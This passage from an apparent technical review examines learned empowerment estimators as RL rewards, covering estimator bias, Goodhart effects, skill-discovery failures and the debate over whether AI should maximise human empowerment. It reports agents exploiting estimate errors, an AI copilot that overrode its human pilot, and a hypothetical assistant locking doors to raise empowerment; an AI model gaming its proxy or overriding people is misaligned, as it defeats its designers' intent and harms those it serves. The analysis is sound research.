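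A robot with two independent arms should have twice the empowerment of a robot with one, but if the estimate has levelled off, this doubling failure would leave the robot with almost no reward for freeing a trapped second arm. Song and Ermon conclude that optimising these estimates does not necessarily optimise mutual information, even when the resulting system works well.

A good average can also hide local errors. Czyż and colleagues trained critics on 2,500 points from a mixture of four Gaussians with 0.36 nats of information. On another 2,500 points, the estimates were close, at 0.32 to 0.35 nats. But the critics' scores for individual pairs did not match the true values well, and Czyż and colleagues suggest that the mismatch occurs where data are sparse. These errors matter little if only the average is needed, but a policy is rewarded with the score of each individual outcome, so it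 can learn to produce the rare outcomes that score too high.

### Sixteen skills that do nothing

When a decoder has memorised its training data, as with the immobile robot and its noisy camera, the size of the error depends on the decoder's confidence. Suppose the robot has sixteen equally likely skills, none of which has any effect, and the decoder assigns probability 0.99 to the skill it picks. It scores log₂ 0.99 + 4 ≈ 3.99 bits on its training episodes. On new episodes it picks the wrong skill 15 times in 16. The true skill then gets a fifteenth of the remaining 0.01, which scores −6.55 bits, so the average over new episodes is about −5.9 bits.

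| Decoder's confidence | Estimate on training episodes (bits) | Estimate on new episodes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 (no training) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.85 | −2.8 |
| 0.99 | 3.99 | −5.9 |
| 0.999 | 4.00 | −9.0 |

By the time the decoder's confidence reaches 0.5, the training estimate already has most of its eventual error, while the estimate on new episodes has hardly changed. Further training can add at most one bit to the training estimate, but it can lower the estimate on new episodes without limit.

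With sixteen skills, a memorising decoder's estimate can be too high by at most 4 bits, the entropy of the codes. With continuous codes, which never repeat, a memorising InfoNCE critic's estimate can reach log K, or 10 bits for K = 1,024. If a Donsker–Varadhan critic scores every real pair it has seen F and every shuffled pair zero, its estimate is exactly F, and the formula does not limit F.

*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* recommends using the training estimate from the point in training when the estimate on separate test data peaks. For the sixteen useless skills, the test estimate is highest before any training, so the rule correctly gives zero. But the rule was designed for a fixed dataset, and an agent's data change as its policy changes.

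### Choosing the best of a thousand

Even if an estimator's errors average zero, an agent that maximises the estimate will favour states whose empowerment is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 states have the same true empowerment, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The largest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is on average about 0.97 bits too high. With 10 states, the average overestimate is 0.46 bits, and with a million it is about 1.46 bits.

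Choosing states by their estimated empowerment still selects states with high true empowerment if the true differences are large enough. If true empowerment varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the state with the highest estimate out of 1,000 appears about 2.2 bits above the average, and its true empowerment is 1.7 bits above the average. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 bits, the state with the highest estimate appears 1.03 bits above the average, but its true empowerment is only 0.10 bits above it.

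Errors are more dangerous when their typical size varies between states. Suppose true empowerment is the same everywhere, but the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits in 990 familiar states and 1 bit in 10 unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate then belongs to an unfamiliar state about 99 times in 100. Maximising the estimate therefore sends the agent to states where the estimator is least reliable. For a Donsker–Varadhan estimator, these may include the states where the agent really has the most control.

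These figures assume independent errors, but a network usually makes similar errors in similar states. A thousand neighbouring states therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find a large error, although a whole region may share one. An error must also persist for the policy to learn to exploit it. Policy training averages over many batches, so errors that change sign from batch to batch mostly cancel, but a bias stored in a network's weights remains until new data correct it.

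The normal distribution matters too, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often such errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. For example, suppose a network overestimates one state in 1,000 by 5 bits, and that state is a dead end. A search over 10 random states will find such a state about 1% of the time, while a search over 1,000 will find one 63% of the time. The more thorough search can therefore leave the agent with less control.

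### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the arithmetic above describes one of them. Here the goal is true empowerment and the proxy is its estimate.

A *regressional* effect occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus a normally distributed error, and consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example, true empowerment has a standard deviation of 0.6 bits and the errors 0.3, so the correction keeps only 80% of a state's apparent advantage. It would heavily discount the 10 unfamiliar states. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and few estimators of mutual information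 come with confidence intervals.

*Extremal* effects arise when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Examples include a value network's estimate for a ledge the agent has never visited and a critic's score for a rare outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant also include instruments that go wrong beyond their design range, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. The InfoNCE ceiling is an error of this type. Bayes' rule helps less here, because errors measured in familiar states are weak evidence about errors in unfamiliar ones.

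A *causal* effect occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without acting through the goal. High decoder accuracy normally results from control, but memorable details in the training data can also produce it. A policy that learns to seek such details raises accuracy without gaining control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward model may give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

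The *adversarial* kind is harder to apply. Manheim and Garrabrant require only an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. They include cases where an incentive creates the difference, as when a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed cobras. Any policy trained on an estimate of empowerment meets this definition, since its reward is the estimate and the designer wants actual control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a narrower definition, under which the policy must actively manipulate the proxy. The paper says that the models in its experiments were probably not capable of this, and warns that its results might not hold for models that were.

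A simple skill-learning policy can exploit its decoder without a strategy or a model of the decoder, because it repeats whatever scored well. The policy and decoder are both trained to raise the same estimate, and neither is trained to keep it down, so an error that raises it can persist.

### Five estimators on the same data

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) compared five empowerment estimators in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They trained all five on the same recordings of simulated robots, without letting any agent act during training. They then mapped estimated empowerment for a four-legged robot in a maze and for the same robot in an arena with a ball.

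Their own estimator learns where each of 50 skills would lead and calculates how easily the destinations can be told apart. In the maze, its estimates peaked at the corridor junctions and fell in the dead ends. In the arena, they peaked around the ball. The four rivals, which Garg and colleagues adapted from methods meant for agents that act during training, did worse:

- An estimator based on the skill-learning method DADS was at its ceiling almost everywhere. With 15 skills, that ceiling is 3.9 bits.
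- A Donsker–Varadhan estimator was "virtually unbounded", which Garg and colleagues link to its known high variance.
- A contrastive estimator gave a reasonable but noisy map that captured only the coarser trends.
- A variant of the contrastive estimator that compared real actions with actions from a learned imitation of the recorded behaviour also failed.

The DADS version's saturation is unsurprising because it assigns a skill to each recorded movement after seeing where the movement ended. If the recorded outcomes from a state are varied enough, it can sort them into 15 groups and reach the ceiling, whether or not an agent could have chosen between those outcomes. The Donsker–Varadhan estimator was trained with only seven contrasting pairs for each real one, so rare pairs would have had an especially large effect on its average.

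The five methods use the same data, but the comparison is not entirely even because they estimate different quantities. Garg and colleagues' method and the DADS version estimate the information carried by a skill, while the other three estimate the information carried by the single action in the recording. One action among hundreds may have little influence on where a robot ends up, so a correct map for single actions could look quite different from a correct map for skills.

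True empowerment was also unavailable, because computing it over all policies is intractable in these continuous environments. Garg and colleagues instead judged the maps by eye, according to where control ought to be high. This can rule out a map that is flat or unbounded, but it can't determine whether a plausible map is wrong by half a bit or by three. Even their own map depended on its settings. On one set of recordings, the peak at the ball became a hole when they made the penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour ten times stronger. They explain that the recordings near the ball mostly showed the robot dribbling, so the stronger penalty kept the skills from doing anything else. The explanation is plausible, but without true values, someone who did not already expect a peak at the ball could not have told which map was right.

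## What have agents trained on these estimates done?

Some agents trained to maximise a learned estimate of empowerment have gathered materials and made tools without any other reward. Others have hardly moved while their estimates rose. Published reports usually show that an agent behaved badly but rarely show whether its estimate was wrong, so in many failures the agent could have either exploited errors in the estimate or gained real control that was useless. In a few cases, training itself seems not to have worked.

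### Skills that are only poses

The longest record comes from skill discovery, where an agent learns skills that a decoder can tell apart but does not learn to seek out good places to use them. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) used two such methods, DIAYN and DADS, to train a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. In DIAYN, a decoder guesses the skill from a single state, while in DADS a network predicts the next state from the skill. With both methods, the robot stayed near its starting point and took up a different posture for each skill instead of learning to walk.

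Park and colleagues repeated each experiment eight times and measured how much the robot's state changed between the start and end of an episode. In Ant and in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the trained skills changed the state less than a random policy did. Their explanation is that a decoder can identify a skill more reliably when the robot's movements are predictable, and holding a pose makes them very predictable.

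A test with hurdles comes closer to showing a Goodhart effect. The experimenters froze eight HalfCheetah skills and trained a controller to choose among them, with one point for each hurdle the runner cleared. For both DIAYN and DADS, which train skills on an information objective, the controller scored lower with skills trained for 2 million episodes than with skills trained for 500,000. Skills trained instead on an objective that rewards large changes of state improved over the same period.

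These poses look mostly like useless control, because they differ visibly and a decoder can tell them apart without memorising noise. The experimenters also tried giving the decoder only the robot's position, so that posture no longer counted as an outcome, and hiding that position from the policy. With these changes, robots trained with DIAYN and DADS did learn to travel.

In theory, too, an agent can maximise the reward without exploring far, even if the estimate is accurate. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) analyses the reward assuming that the agent has a perfect model of where each skill goes, which rules out estimator error. With N equally likely skills, the reward can't exceed log N, and a skill earns that maximum in any state that no other skill visits, so it gains nothing by exploring further. In an example from *CIC* (2022), four skills on a grid of 100 cells achieve the maximum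 information of 2 bits by moving to four cells next to the start. Neither argument proves that the estimates for Ant were accurate, and some may also have been too high.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) cites three earlier reports of static skills, and *COLLIE* (2026) still lists static behaviour as a risk of maximising mutual information. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that maximising mutual information does not favour meaningful behaviour over arbitrary movements that a decoder can tell apart. Its method uses competitive games to decide which behaviours are worth learning, and uses mutual information only to sort them into separate skills.

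### A dispute about the cause

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, blamed mutual information itself, because it measures whether outcomes differ but not by how much. Their method, METRA, rewards skills for travelling far in different directions, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps between them. They compared it with earlier methods in five simulated environments, with eight random seeds, and measured how much ground the robots covered or how many kitchen tasks they completed. DIAYN and DADS explored little. METRA was the only method with which robots learned to walk from camera images alone.

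However, methods that reward only exploration, with no information term, also covered little ground in Ant and in the image-based humanoid task. Low coverage in these difficult tasks is therefore weak evidence against mutual information as an objective, since some of the agents may simply have failed to train well.

Zheng and colleagues replied that METRA is itself largely a mutual-information method. Like SEE, METRA trains a map of states, and they showed that its training objective for the map approximates a contrastive lower bound on information. METRA's theory requires every step to cover a distance of at most 1 on the map, but they found that the algorithm enforces this only on average. After 20 million steps in Ant, the mean squared distance was 0.988, close to the 1 that their analysis predicts, but individual steps varied widely. When they replaced METRA's objective for the map with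 the contrastive one, the robot covered as much ground as before.

The difference is that METRA omits the normaliser from the policy's reward. Zheng and colleagues interpret this omission as adding an exploration bonus to mutual information. Their own method, which also omits the normaliser, roughly matched METRA on most of six tasks, with ten seeds. They conclude that effective skill learning can still be based on mutual information, but that maximising it alone may not be enough to produce diverse skills.

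The two groups disagree more about how to describe the remedy than about how the agents behaved. Both found that a policy rewarded with mutual information alone did not learn to walk in Ant. Zheng and colleagues also tried three other critics, one with a single network for the pair of states and two based on distances, and called the results "catastrophic" for performance. They judged all these variants by how much ground the agent covered. That measure doesn't show whether the estimates were high, so the failures can't be classified.

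### Estimates and abilities that rose together

The agents in these studies only learned skills, whereas SEE also seeks out states with high potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee meaningful behaviour, so they chose an external measure for each of their four tasks. They trained agents with five seeds per task and tested them in 128 new environments.

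| Task | What the critic sees | External measure | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features, including joint angles and positions | Distance from the centre of the arena | Went to the central area, from which the skills spread out |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Distance from the ball | Went to the ball, then kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three blocks | The gripper's distance from the blocks | Moved the gripper behind the blocks, then knocked them in different directions |
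| Craftax-Classic | The inventory (12 features) | Achievements unlocked | Gathered materials and made tools |

In all four tasks, the average estimate rose over training as the external measure improved. In Craftax-Classic, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier agent driven only by intrinsic exploration unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. An agent they rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

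The comparison with earlier work is slightly uneven. Ji and colleagues report the result at one billion steps, but their table of settings lists two billion for the full run. The separate runs that train SEE's critic also add 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted in the total.

Even so, these results are the best evidence that an agent can gain real control by training on a learned estimate. Policies that mainly exploited errors would have been unlikely to walk to a ball or make a pickaxe. However, the designers helped by choosing the critic's inputs. Many Craftax-Classic achievements consist of collecting or making things, so an agent that learns to control its inventory will tend to unlock them. An accurate estimate of control over some other feature might not have led to the same behaviour.

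Early in training, agents built simple houses out of plants and crafting tables when enemies approached. Empowerment may explain less of this behaviour than it seems to. SEE's reward at first omits the normaliser and does not estimate empowerment, so houses built in that phase would be evidence for the exploration reward rather than for empowerment.

Garg and colleagues had a smaller success. They trained their estimator on recordings, froze it, and gave a goal-seeking agent a bonus for visiting states with high estimated empowerment. They expected that rewarding the estimate directly would keep the agent from leaving such states, so they based the bonus on the highest estimate reached during an episode. With five seeds, the bonus raised success on five combinations of task and recorded data and did not reduce it on the others.

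The estimator was frozen, so new experience could not correct its errors, and the agent could in principle have exploited them. But the bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and the agent was always pursuing goals as well. The experiment therefore shows that an imperfect estimate can be a useful guide for a limited time. It provides little evidence about agents that maximise such an estimate throughout training.

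### Rising estimates with poor behaviour

Ji and colleagues also changed parts of SEE one at a time and trained each variant with three seeds. In Ant, the average estimate rose during training for every variant, but only the full method reliably brought the robot near the centre, so nobody could have told which version was working from the estimate alone.

One variant trained the critic on conditional information, using only runs that began where the potential policy stopped. In the Ant environment, this variant produced high estimates and an almost motionless robot. Ji and colleagues attribute both to overfitting on small perturbations.

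Conditional information worked in three other tasks. In AntSoccer, the same variant approached the ball but did not kick it as far as the full method did. In BuilderBench, it did about as well as the full method, and in Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues made it their standard version. The critic received at most 12 features in these three tasks, compared with 42 in Ant.

This pattern is consistent with either fault. The robot may have reliable but useless control over its joint angles, since tiny movements can carry a great deal of information. A critic with 42 inputs also has more chance details to memorise. The full method avoided the problem in Ant by training the critic on pairs of states from all along each skill, which gave it more varied starting states. This slightly favours memorisation as the explanation, because more varied data is a standard way to reduce overfitting. But the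 change also altered the quantity being estimated, so the case cannot be classified.

Another variant used a more flexible critic, which Ji and colleagues call a pair decoder. It receives both states together and can combine them in any way, whereas the original critic places each state on a map separately. The network architecture and training were the same.

In Ant, the flexible critic gave higher estimates, but the robot ended up farther from the centre and its skills moved it a shorter distance. In AntSoccer, the skills barely moved the ball. Over all of training, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares, versus 539 with the full method. Ji and colleagues suggest that the flexible critic fitted the collected data too closely and that the policies then "overfit" to it.

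The higher estimate in Ant may reflect real control over posture that the usual critic could not detect, since a more flexible critic should give a tighter lower bound. Ji and colleagues warn that estimates from different variants are not directly comparable, because the objectives and regularisation differ. The behaviour was clearly worse, but it is unknown whether the agent exploited the estimator or gained real but useless control.

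The third variant, which trained its skills only from each episode's starting point, also failed in BuilderBench, where the gripper ended up far from the blocks. The value network may have overestimated the value of unvisited states and misled the policy. Or its estimates may have been uninformative and left the policy wandering, which would be an ordinary training failure. The published measures don't distinguish between the two.

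In all the Ant results, distance from the centre is a better measure of how useful the behaviour is than of empowerment. Ji and colleagues expect empowerment to be highest near the centre, where the robot has more room to move. But empowerment in this task covers all 42 features, including joint angles, which the robot can control almost anywhere. If most of the information comes from posture, a robot near a wall may have almost as much true empowerment as one in the centre.

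### A low estimate with high achievement

The opposite mismatch occurred in Craftax-Classic, where one variant's empowerment estimate collapsed while its achievement count stayed high. This variant used joint information, the standard choice for the robot tasks. Like the other variants, it was run with three seeds.

One possible reason is that the estimate was too low. Another is that the skills were useful but too similar. If every skill led the agent to make the same pickaxe, the achievement count would rise, but it would be impossible to tell from the inventory which skill was in use. The effective empowerment over the inventory would then truly be zero. In either case, the agent was doing useful things and the estimate was not too high, so this is not an example of estimator exploitation or useless control.

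The reward schedule produced a similar mismatch. Agents trained without the normaliser unlocked the most achievements. Those trained with the full normaliser from the beginning unlocked far fewer, and their estimates were lower too. SEE's gradual schedule gave the highest estimate, but its achievement count was between the other two. Training for a period on a reward that did not estimate empowerment therefore seems to have helped agents reach higher estimated empowerment later, probably because it made them explore.

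### Two older methods

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with VIM (Mohamed and Rezende) and LatentGCE (2021), two earlier methods that also seek states of high potential empowerment. VIM had no public code and LatentGCE's was incomplete, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. They trained three seeds of VIM and five of LatentGCE on the three robot tasks.

VIM's estimates were unstable, and at the start of training they were too large to fit on the plotted scale. The robot hardly moved in Ant or AntSoccer. VIM's decoder had to recover a sequence of 30 actions, each setting eight motors, so an error of 0.1 bits per motor setting would add up to 24 bits. Ji and colleagues report that the decoder's scores destabilised the choice of action sequences, which spoiled the data for further training.

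VIM is best classified as a plain training failure with a large estimation error, because its estimates were highest at the start, before the policy had time to learn to exploit them.

LatentGCE works quite differently. It learns a compressed description of states and action sequences in which the final state depends linearly on the actions, apart from some random noise. The capacity of such a channel has a known formula:

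capacity = max of ½ Σ log(1 + gᵢ pᵢ), where the pᵢ add up to a fixed total P

Here gᵢ is how strongly the i-th independent direction of action affects the final state, and pᵢ is the share of a limited power budget that goes to that direction. An algorithm called water-filling finds the best division of the budget. The result is exact for the learned model but is not a lower bound for the real environment, because the estimate can be too high if the model exaggerates the effect of an action.

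In Ant, LatentGCE's robot stayed roughly in place. In AntSoccer, the robot did not reliably go to the ball. When it reached the ball, it sometimes kicked the ball into the corner of the arena, where it can be kicked in few directions and empowerment should be low.

The corner kicks could be estimator exploitation, if the learned model overestimated control in the corner, or clumsy play by a robot that had learned little. LatentGCE's average estimate did not rise steadily over training, which makes training failure somewhat more likely. Telling the two apart would require comparing the estimates with the ball in the corner and in the open, but the published curves for this task only give averages.

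Both methods also measure control through fixed sequences of actions, 30 steps long for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE. A legged robot may have little control of this kind anywhere in the arena, so even an accurate estimate might have given the policy little guidance. The comparison with SEE therefore tests the definition of empowerment as well as the quality of the estimators.

### How few experiments checked the true value

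Only two of these studies compared a learned estimate of empowerment with values from a known model of the environment, both on simple problems. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) tested an earlier version of LatentGCE on a pendulum that the agent observed through images. They found the learned map of empowerment "qualitatively similar" to one calculated from the pendulum's known equations. An agent trained on the learned map swung the pendulum up and balanced it at the top, where the calculated values are also high. This is good evidence against serious exploitation of the estimate in that case, although the maps were compared only by eye.

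The second comparison is a preliminary test by Ji and colleagues on a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly rated the upright pendulum and the centre of the box highest, but VIM did not. The test used only one training seed for each map and did not include SEE. Mohamed and Rezende found a close match for VIM in small static rooms, but that success did not carry over to the pendulum, which is also a simple environment.

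Ji and colleagues report estimates and external measures for Ant, AntSoccer, BuilderBench and Craftax-Classic, but not the true information. A correct map for a pendulum can't substitute for it, since LatentGCE produced one and the four-legged robot trained on its estimates still stood almost still.

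## Would an exact measure of empowerment solve the problem?

An exact measure of empowerment would stop agents from exploiting errors in the estimate, but they could still seek useless control. How much this matters depends on how closely true empowerment tracks the ability to reach goals. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that no other proxy tracks this ability as reliably in the long run, so a safe AI could maximise humanity's empowerment without a detailed model of human values. Theorems from 2026 support part of this claim, but they also give cases where empowerment is high and the control is worthless.

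### Cannell's case for empowerment

The argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps. A composer and a malaria researcher both do better if they stay alive, learn more and have money. Cannell argues that over a long enough period, almost all reasonable goals have nearly the same best plan, which is to gain power, and that empowerment measures progress on that plan.

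In the discussion below the essay, Cannell writes this as a limit. Let V(wₜ) be the value that a person places on the state of the world at time t, P(wₜ) the person's power in that state, and β the discount factor, which sets how much later times count. As β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present,

best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

If this is right, empowerment is an exception to the usual Goodhart effect, because planning further ahead should bring the proxy closer to its target.

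Cannell also argues that because human values change, errors in any model of them accumulate over time, so a careful AI would end up considering a very wide range of possible future values. Cannell holds that maximising empowerment is equivalent to serving that whole range, whereas an AI with one specific model of values could make a mistake permanent.

Results from a small world give the argument some support. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment from the known rules of a five-by-five grid in which a key opens extra areas. An agent that sought high empowerment fetched the key and carried it to the centre, from which it could reach the most places. They also cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that optimal agents prefer actions that keep many options open when the reward is uncertain and certain symmetry assumptions hold. That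 result is weaker than Cannell's limit, because two agents can both prefer open options and still follow different plans.

### What the argument concedes

Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for some goals, such as those of a person who wants to die, and that it covers only the long-term part of what people value. For the short term, Cannell would add a learned model of human values, which explains the "almost" in the title.

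Cannell also concedes that practical systems must rely on approximations, and that some of these would break the convergence "in ways that matter". Cannell argues that developers are unlikely to use such approximations, because they would handicap an AI seeking its own power just as much as one seeking to empower people. This gives developers a reason to look for better estimators, but it doesn't make the existing ones safe for an assistant to maximise.

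The exact measure also has faults, because channel capacity counts every sequence of actions as available. In Cannell's example, some sequence of keystrokes would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out that sequence, but an exact calculation would treat anyone with an internet connection as already controlling the money. Cannell suggests counting only the actions that a realistic model of the agent could produce, and thinks that practical approximations may already reduce the problem, in which case a good approximation could be more useful in this respect than the exact value.

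Measuring control at the agent's sensors creates another loophole. In a text world, for example, a command that echoes whatever the agent types gives it almost complete control over its own input. To fix this, Cannell proposes measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead.

### Power that nobody gets to spend

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, objects that people want power mainly for other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that maximised people's future power would favour their accumulating resources and never spending them, and would have a reason to change people so that they no longer wanted to spend them. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's essay, compared human goals to rivers that all run into the same ocean, where it is no longer possible to tell where each one began.

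In replies that Byrnes included in the text, Cannell says that power now serves values later, so current power should be compared with later values. If an AI were built to maximise human power in 2048, its objective would not depend on how people used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would remove this particular problem. Without one, the AI would always be maximising people's future power, so its objective would never favour their using that power now. Cannell would handle this with a learned discount rate and a model of short-term values.

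Another commenter on Cannell's essay points out that the period is hard to choose. If it is too short, the AI ignores long-term benefits, and if it is too long, the AI never lets anyone spend anything. The commenter cites an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the reward put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, apparently because a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell replied that the game was too short for convergence, and that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and a long mission followed touchdown. That is plausible, but the proxy's value then depends on how far ahead the designer tells the AI to look.

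Byrnes also sees a Goodhart effect that exact measurement would not remove. Trust and friendship currently help people gain power, but a system of automated contracts might coordinate people better. An AI that was very good at maximising power would find such cases and replace people's desire for friendship with a desire for power. Cannell answers that the short-term value model would protect friendship, and that a conservative definition of "humanity" would limit how far the AI could change people. But both safeguards require some knowledge of what people value, which empowerment was supposed to make largely unnecessary. Byrnes suspects that with good enough additions of this kind, the empowerment term would no longer be needed.

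Most of this dispute is about future AI systems that nobody can test yet. The theorems cover the narrower question of whether an agent with high empowerment can do well at a goal it learns about later.

### A guarantee for discrete worlds

Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with a finite number of states, the answer is partly yes. In their setting, an agent already has a set of skills when it learns how much reward each state gives. The rewards are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, so no state is better than another in advance. The agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let J be the reward it gets this way, averaged over all possible draws. A fixed skill would average zero, so J is the value of being able to choose. They prove that

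J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The bound is therefore about half the mutual information in nats. The proof compares each skill's outcomes with the average outcomes across all skills. Mutual information can be large only when these differ widely, and when they do, being able to choose a skill is valuable.

In the dry hall with one skill for each of the four rooms, the mutual information is 1.39 nats, so J must be at least 0.69. If only the rooms count as states, J is actually 2.06. Each reward's variance equals the number of states, so that splitting a state into two identical halves doesn't change J. Here J is well above the guaranteed minimum, and the guarantee gets looser as the number of rooms grows.

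However, a lower bound on empowerment may not rank states correctly. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. The first has two skills, each of which always reaches its own destination. The second has three skills, each of which reaches its own destination 23 times in 30 and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and only 0.57 bits in the second, but J is 0.80 in the first and 0.95 in the second. An agent that maximises J would therefore choose the second state, where its skills are less useful.

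The example depends partly on how Ji and colleagues scale the rewards, since the trio's world has more states and therefore a larger variance. If the variance were 1 in both worlds, J would be slightly higher for the pair (0.56) than for the trio (0.55). But a small change would restore the reversal. If each of the three skills succeeded 80% of the time, J would be 0.59 for the trio, although its empowerment would still be only 0.66 bits.

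### Unlimited bits in a tiny region

The guarantee does not extend to continuous worlds with smooth rewards. The earlier result that any number of distinct skills can fit within an arbitrarily small distance comes from the following construction. An agent has K skills, and each takes it in one step to a separate end state, where it stays. An observer checks the agent's state at a random time. With probability 1 − γ, the agent is still at its starting point and the observer learns nothing. With probability γ, it is in an end state, which identifies the skill. The mutual information between the skill and the observed state is therefore γ log K.

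This value does not depend on the distance between the end states, so Ji and colleagues put them all inside a ball of radius ε. They then consider any reward function for which the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states. With such a reward function, the expected rewards of any two skills can differ by at most 2γε.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and 1,024 end states lie within a millimetre of one point. The agent's empowerment is then 9.5 bits, but with distances in metres, its best skill can earn at most 0.0019 more reward than its worst. If about a million end states lie in the same space, empowerment doubles to 19 bits and the limit on the difference in reward stays the same. With a continuous range of end states, empowerment is infinite. The robots that learned to strike slightly different poses instead of walking are a milder case of this.

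Infinite values also make it impossible to compare states. Without noise in the outcomes, a robot wedged in a corner has infinite empowerment if it can turn one joint through a continuous range of angles, and so does a robot in the open. Adding noise makes the values finite, but the designer then has to decide how small a difference between outcomes should count.

Real rewards are not always smooth, which limits what the theorem shows. A millimetre matters a great deal to a surgeon, or to someone turning a key in a lock, and the theorem does not imply that fine control is always worthless. But empowerment gives the same score to fine control of a scalpel as to fine control of a speck of dust.

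### When only some features matter

The guarantee for discrete worlds also assumes that rewards vary equally in every direction, so that any difference between outcomes might turn out to matter. If they vary less in some directions than in others, Ji and colleagues show that the bound shrinks to

J ≥ √λ_min × I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π))

where λ_min is the variance of the rewards in the direction in which they vary least. If there is even one difference between outcomes that never affects the reward, λ_min is zero and the guarantee disappears. For human goals this will almost always be the case.

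The skills may still be useful without the guarantee, but Ji and colleagues also construct a case where they are worthless. They take the same K end states and choose rewards that never distinguish between them. In the hall, for example, the reward might depend only on whether the agent is in a room or still in the hall. The agent's skills let it choose exactly which room to enter, but it gains nothing from the choice. Adding more rooms would raise its empowerment without limit, while J would stay at exactly zero.

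### Four goals and seven useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the question to a robot that assists a person. The person has one of N possible goals, and the robot does not know which. Alongside exact empowerment, they define two measures that refer to the goal. *Attainment* measures how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. If no sequence of states satisfies two goals and every goal is equally likely, then

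a floor that rises with attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The left inequality holds because, if people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually infer the goal from the outcome. The right inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could convey. High attainment therefore requires a minimum level of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any attainment.

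The counterexample can be pictured as a person in a hallway with four doors and a board of seven switches. The person wants to enter one particular room, and nobody has any use for the switches. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either unlock the doors or make the switches work, but not both.

| What the robot does | Possible histories | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
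|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the switches work and locks the doors | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Unlocks the doors and freezes the switches | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

When the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or leave the board alone, which gives them eight distinguishable choices at each step. If the doors are unlocked, they can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hallway throughout. A robot that maximised exact empowerment would lock all four doors.

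The result also holds if we count only final states instead of whole histories. The person can leave the board in 64 different positions, which gives 6 bits, but can end up in only five places, which gives 2.32 bits. Two working switches are enough to produce the result, since over three steps they allow 27 histories, more than the 13 that the unlocked doors allow.

Looking further ahead makes the problem worse. Over ten steps, the seven switches give 30 bits and the doors only 5.36. Cannell's argument relies on empowerment and goals converging over long planning periods, but they converge only if one form of control can be converted into another, as money can. Control over the switches can't be converted into anything else, yet it still counts in full towards empowerment.

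Real assistants will seldom face such a stark choice, and the example does not show how often the problem would occur. But the imbalance behind it is common. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, so most of what they could control in a detailed world is irrelevant to their goals.

### An interface that delivers the wrong goal

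Goal revelation gives the useless switches a score of zero, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it has a fault that exact empowerment shares. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way whatever the goal. An observer learns the goal when the interface works and learns nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

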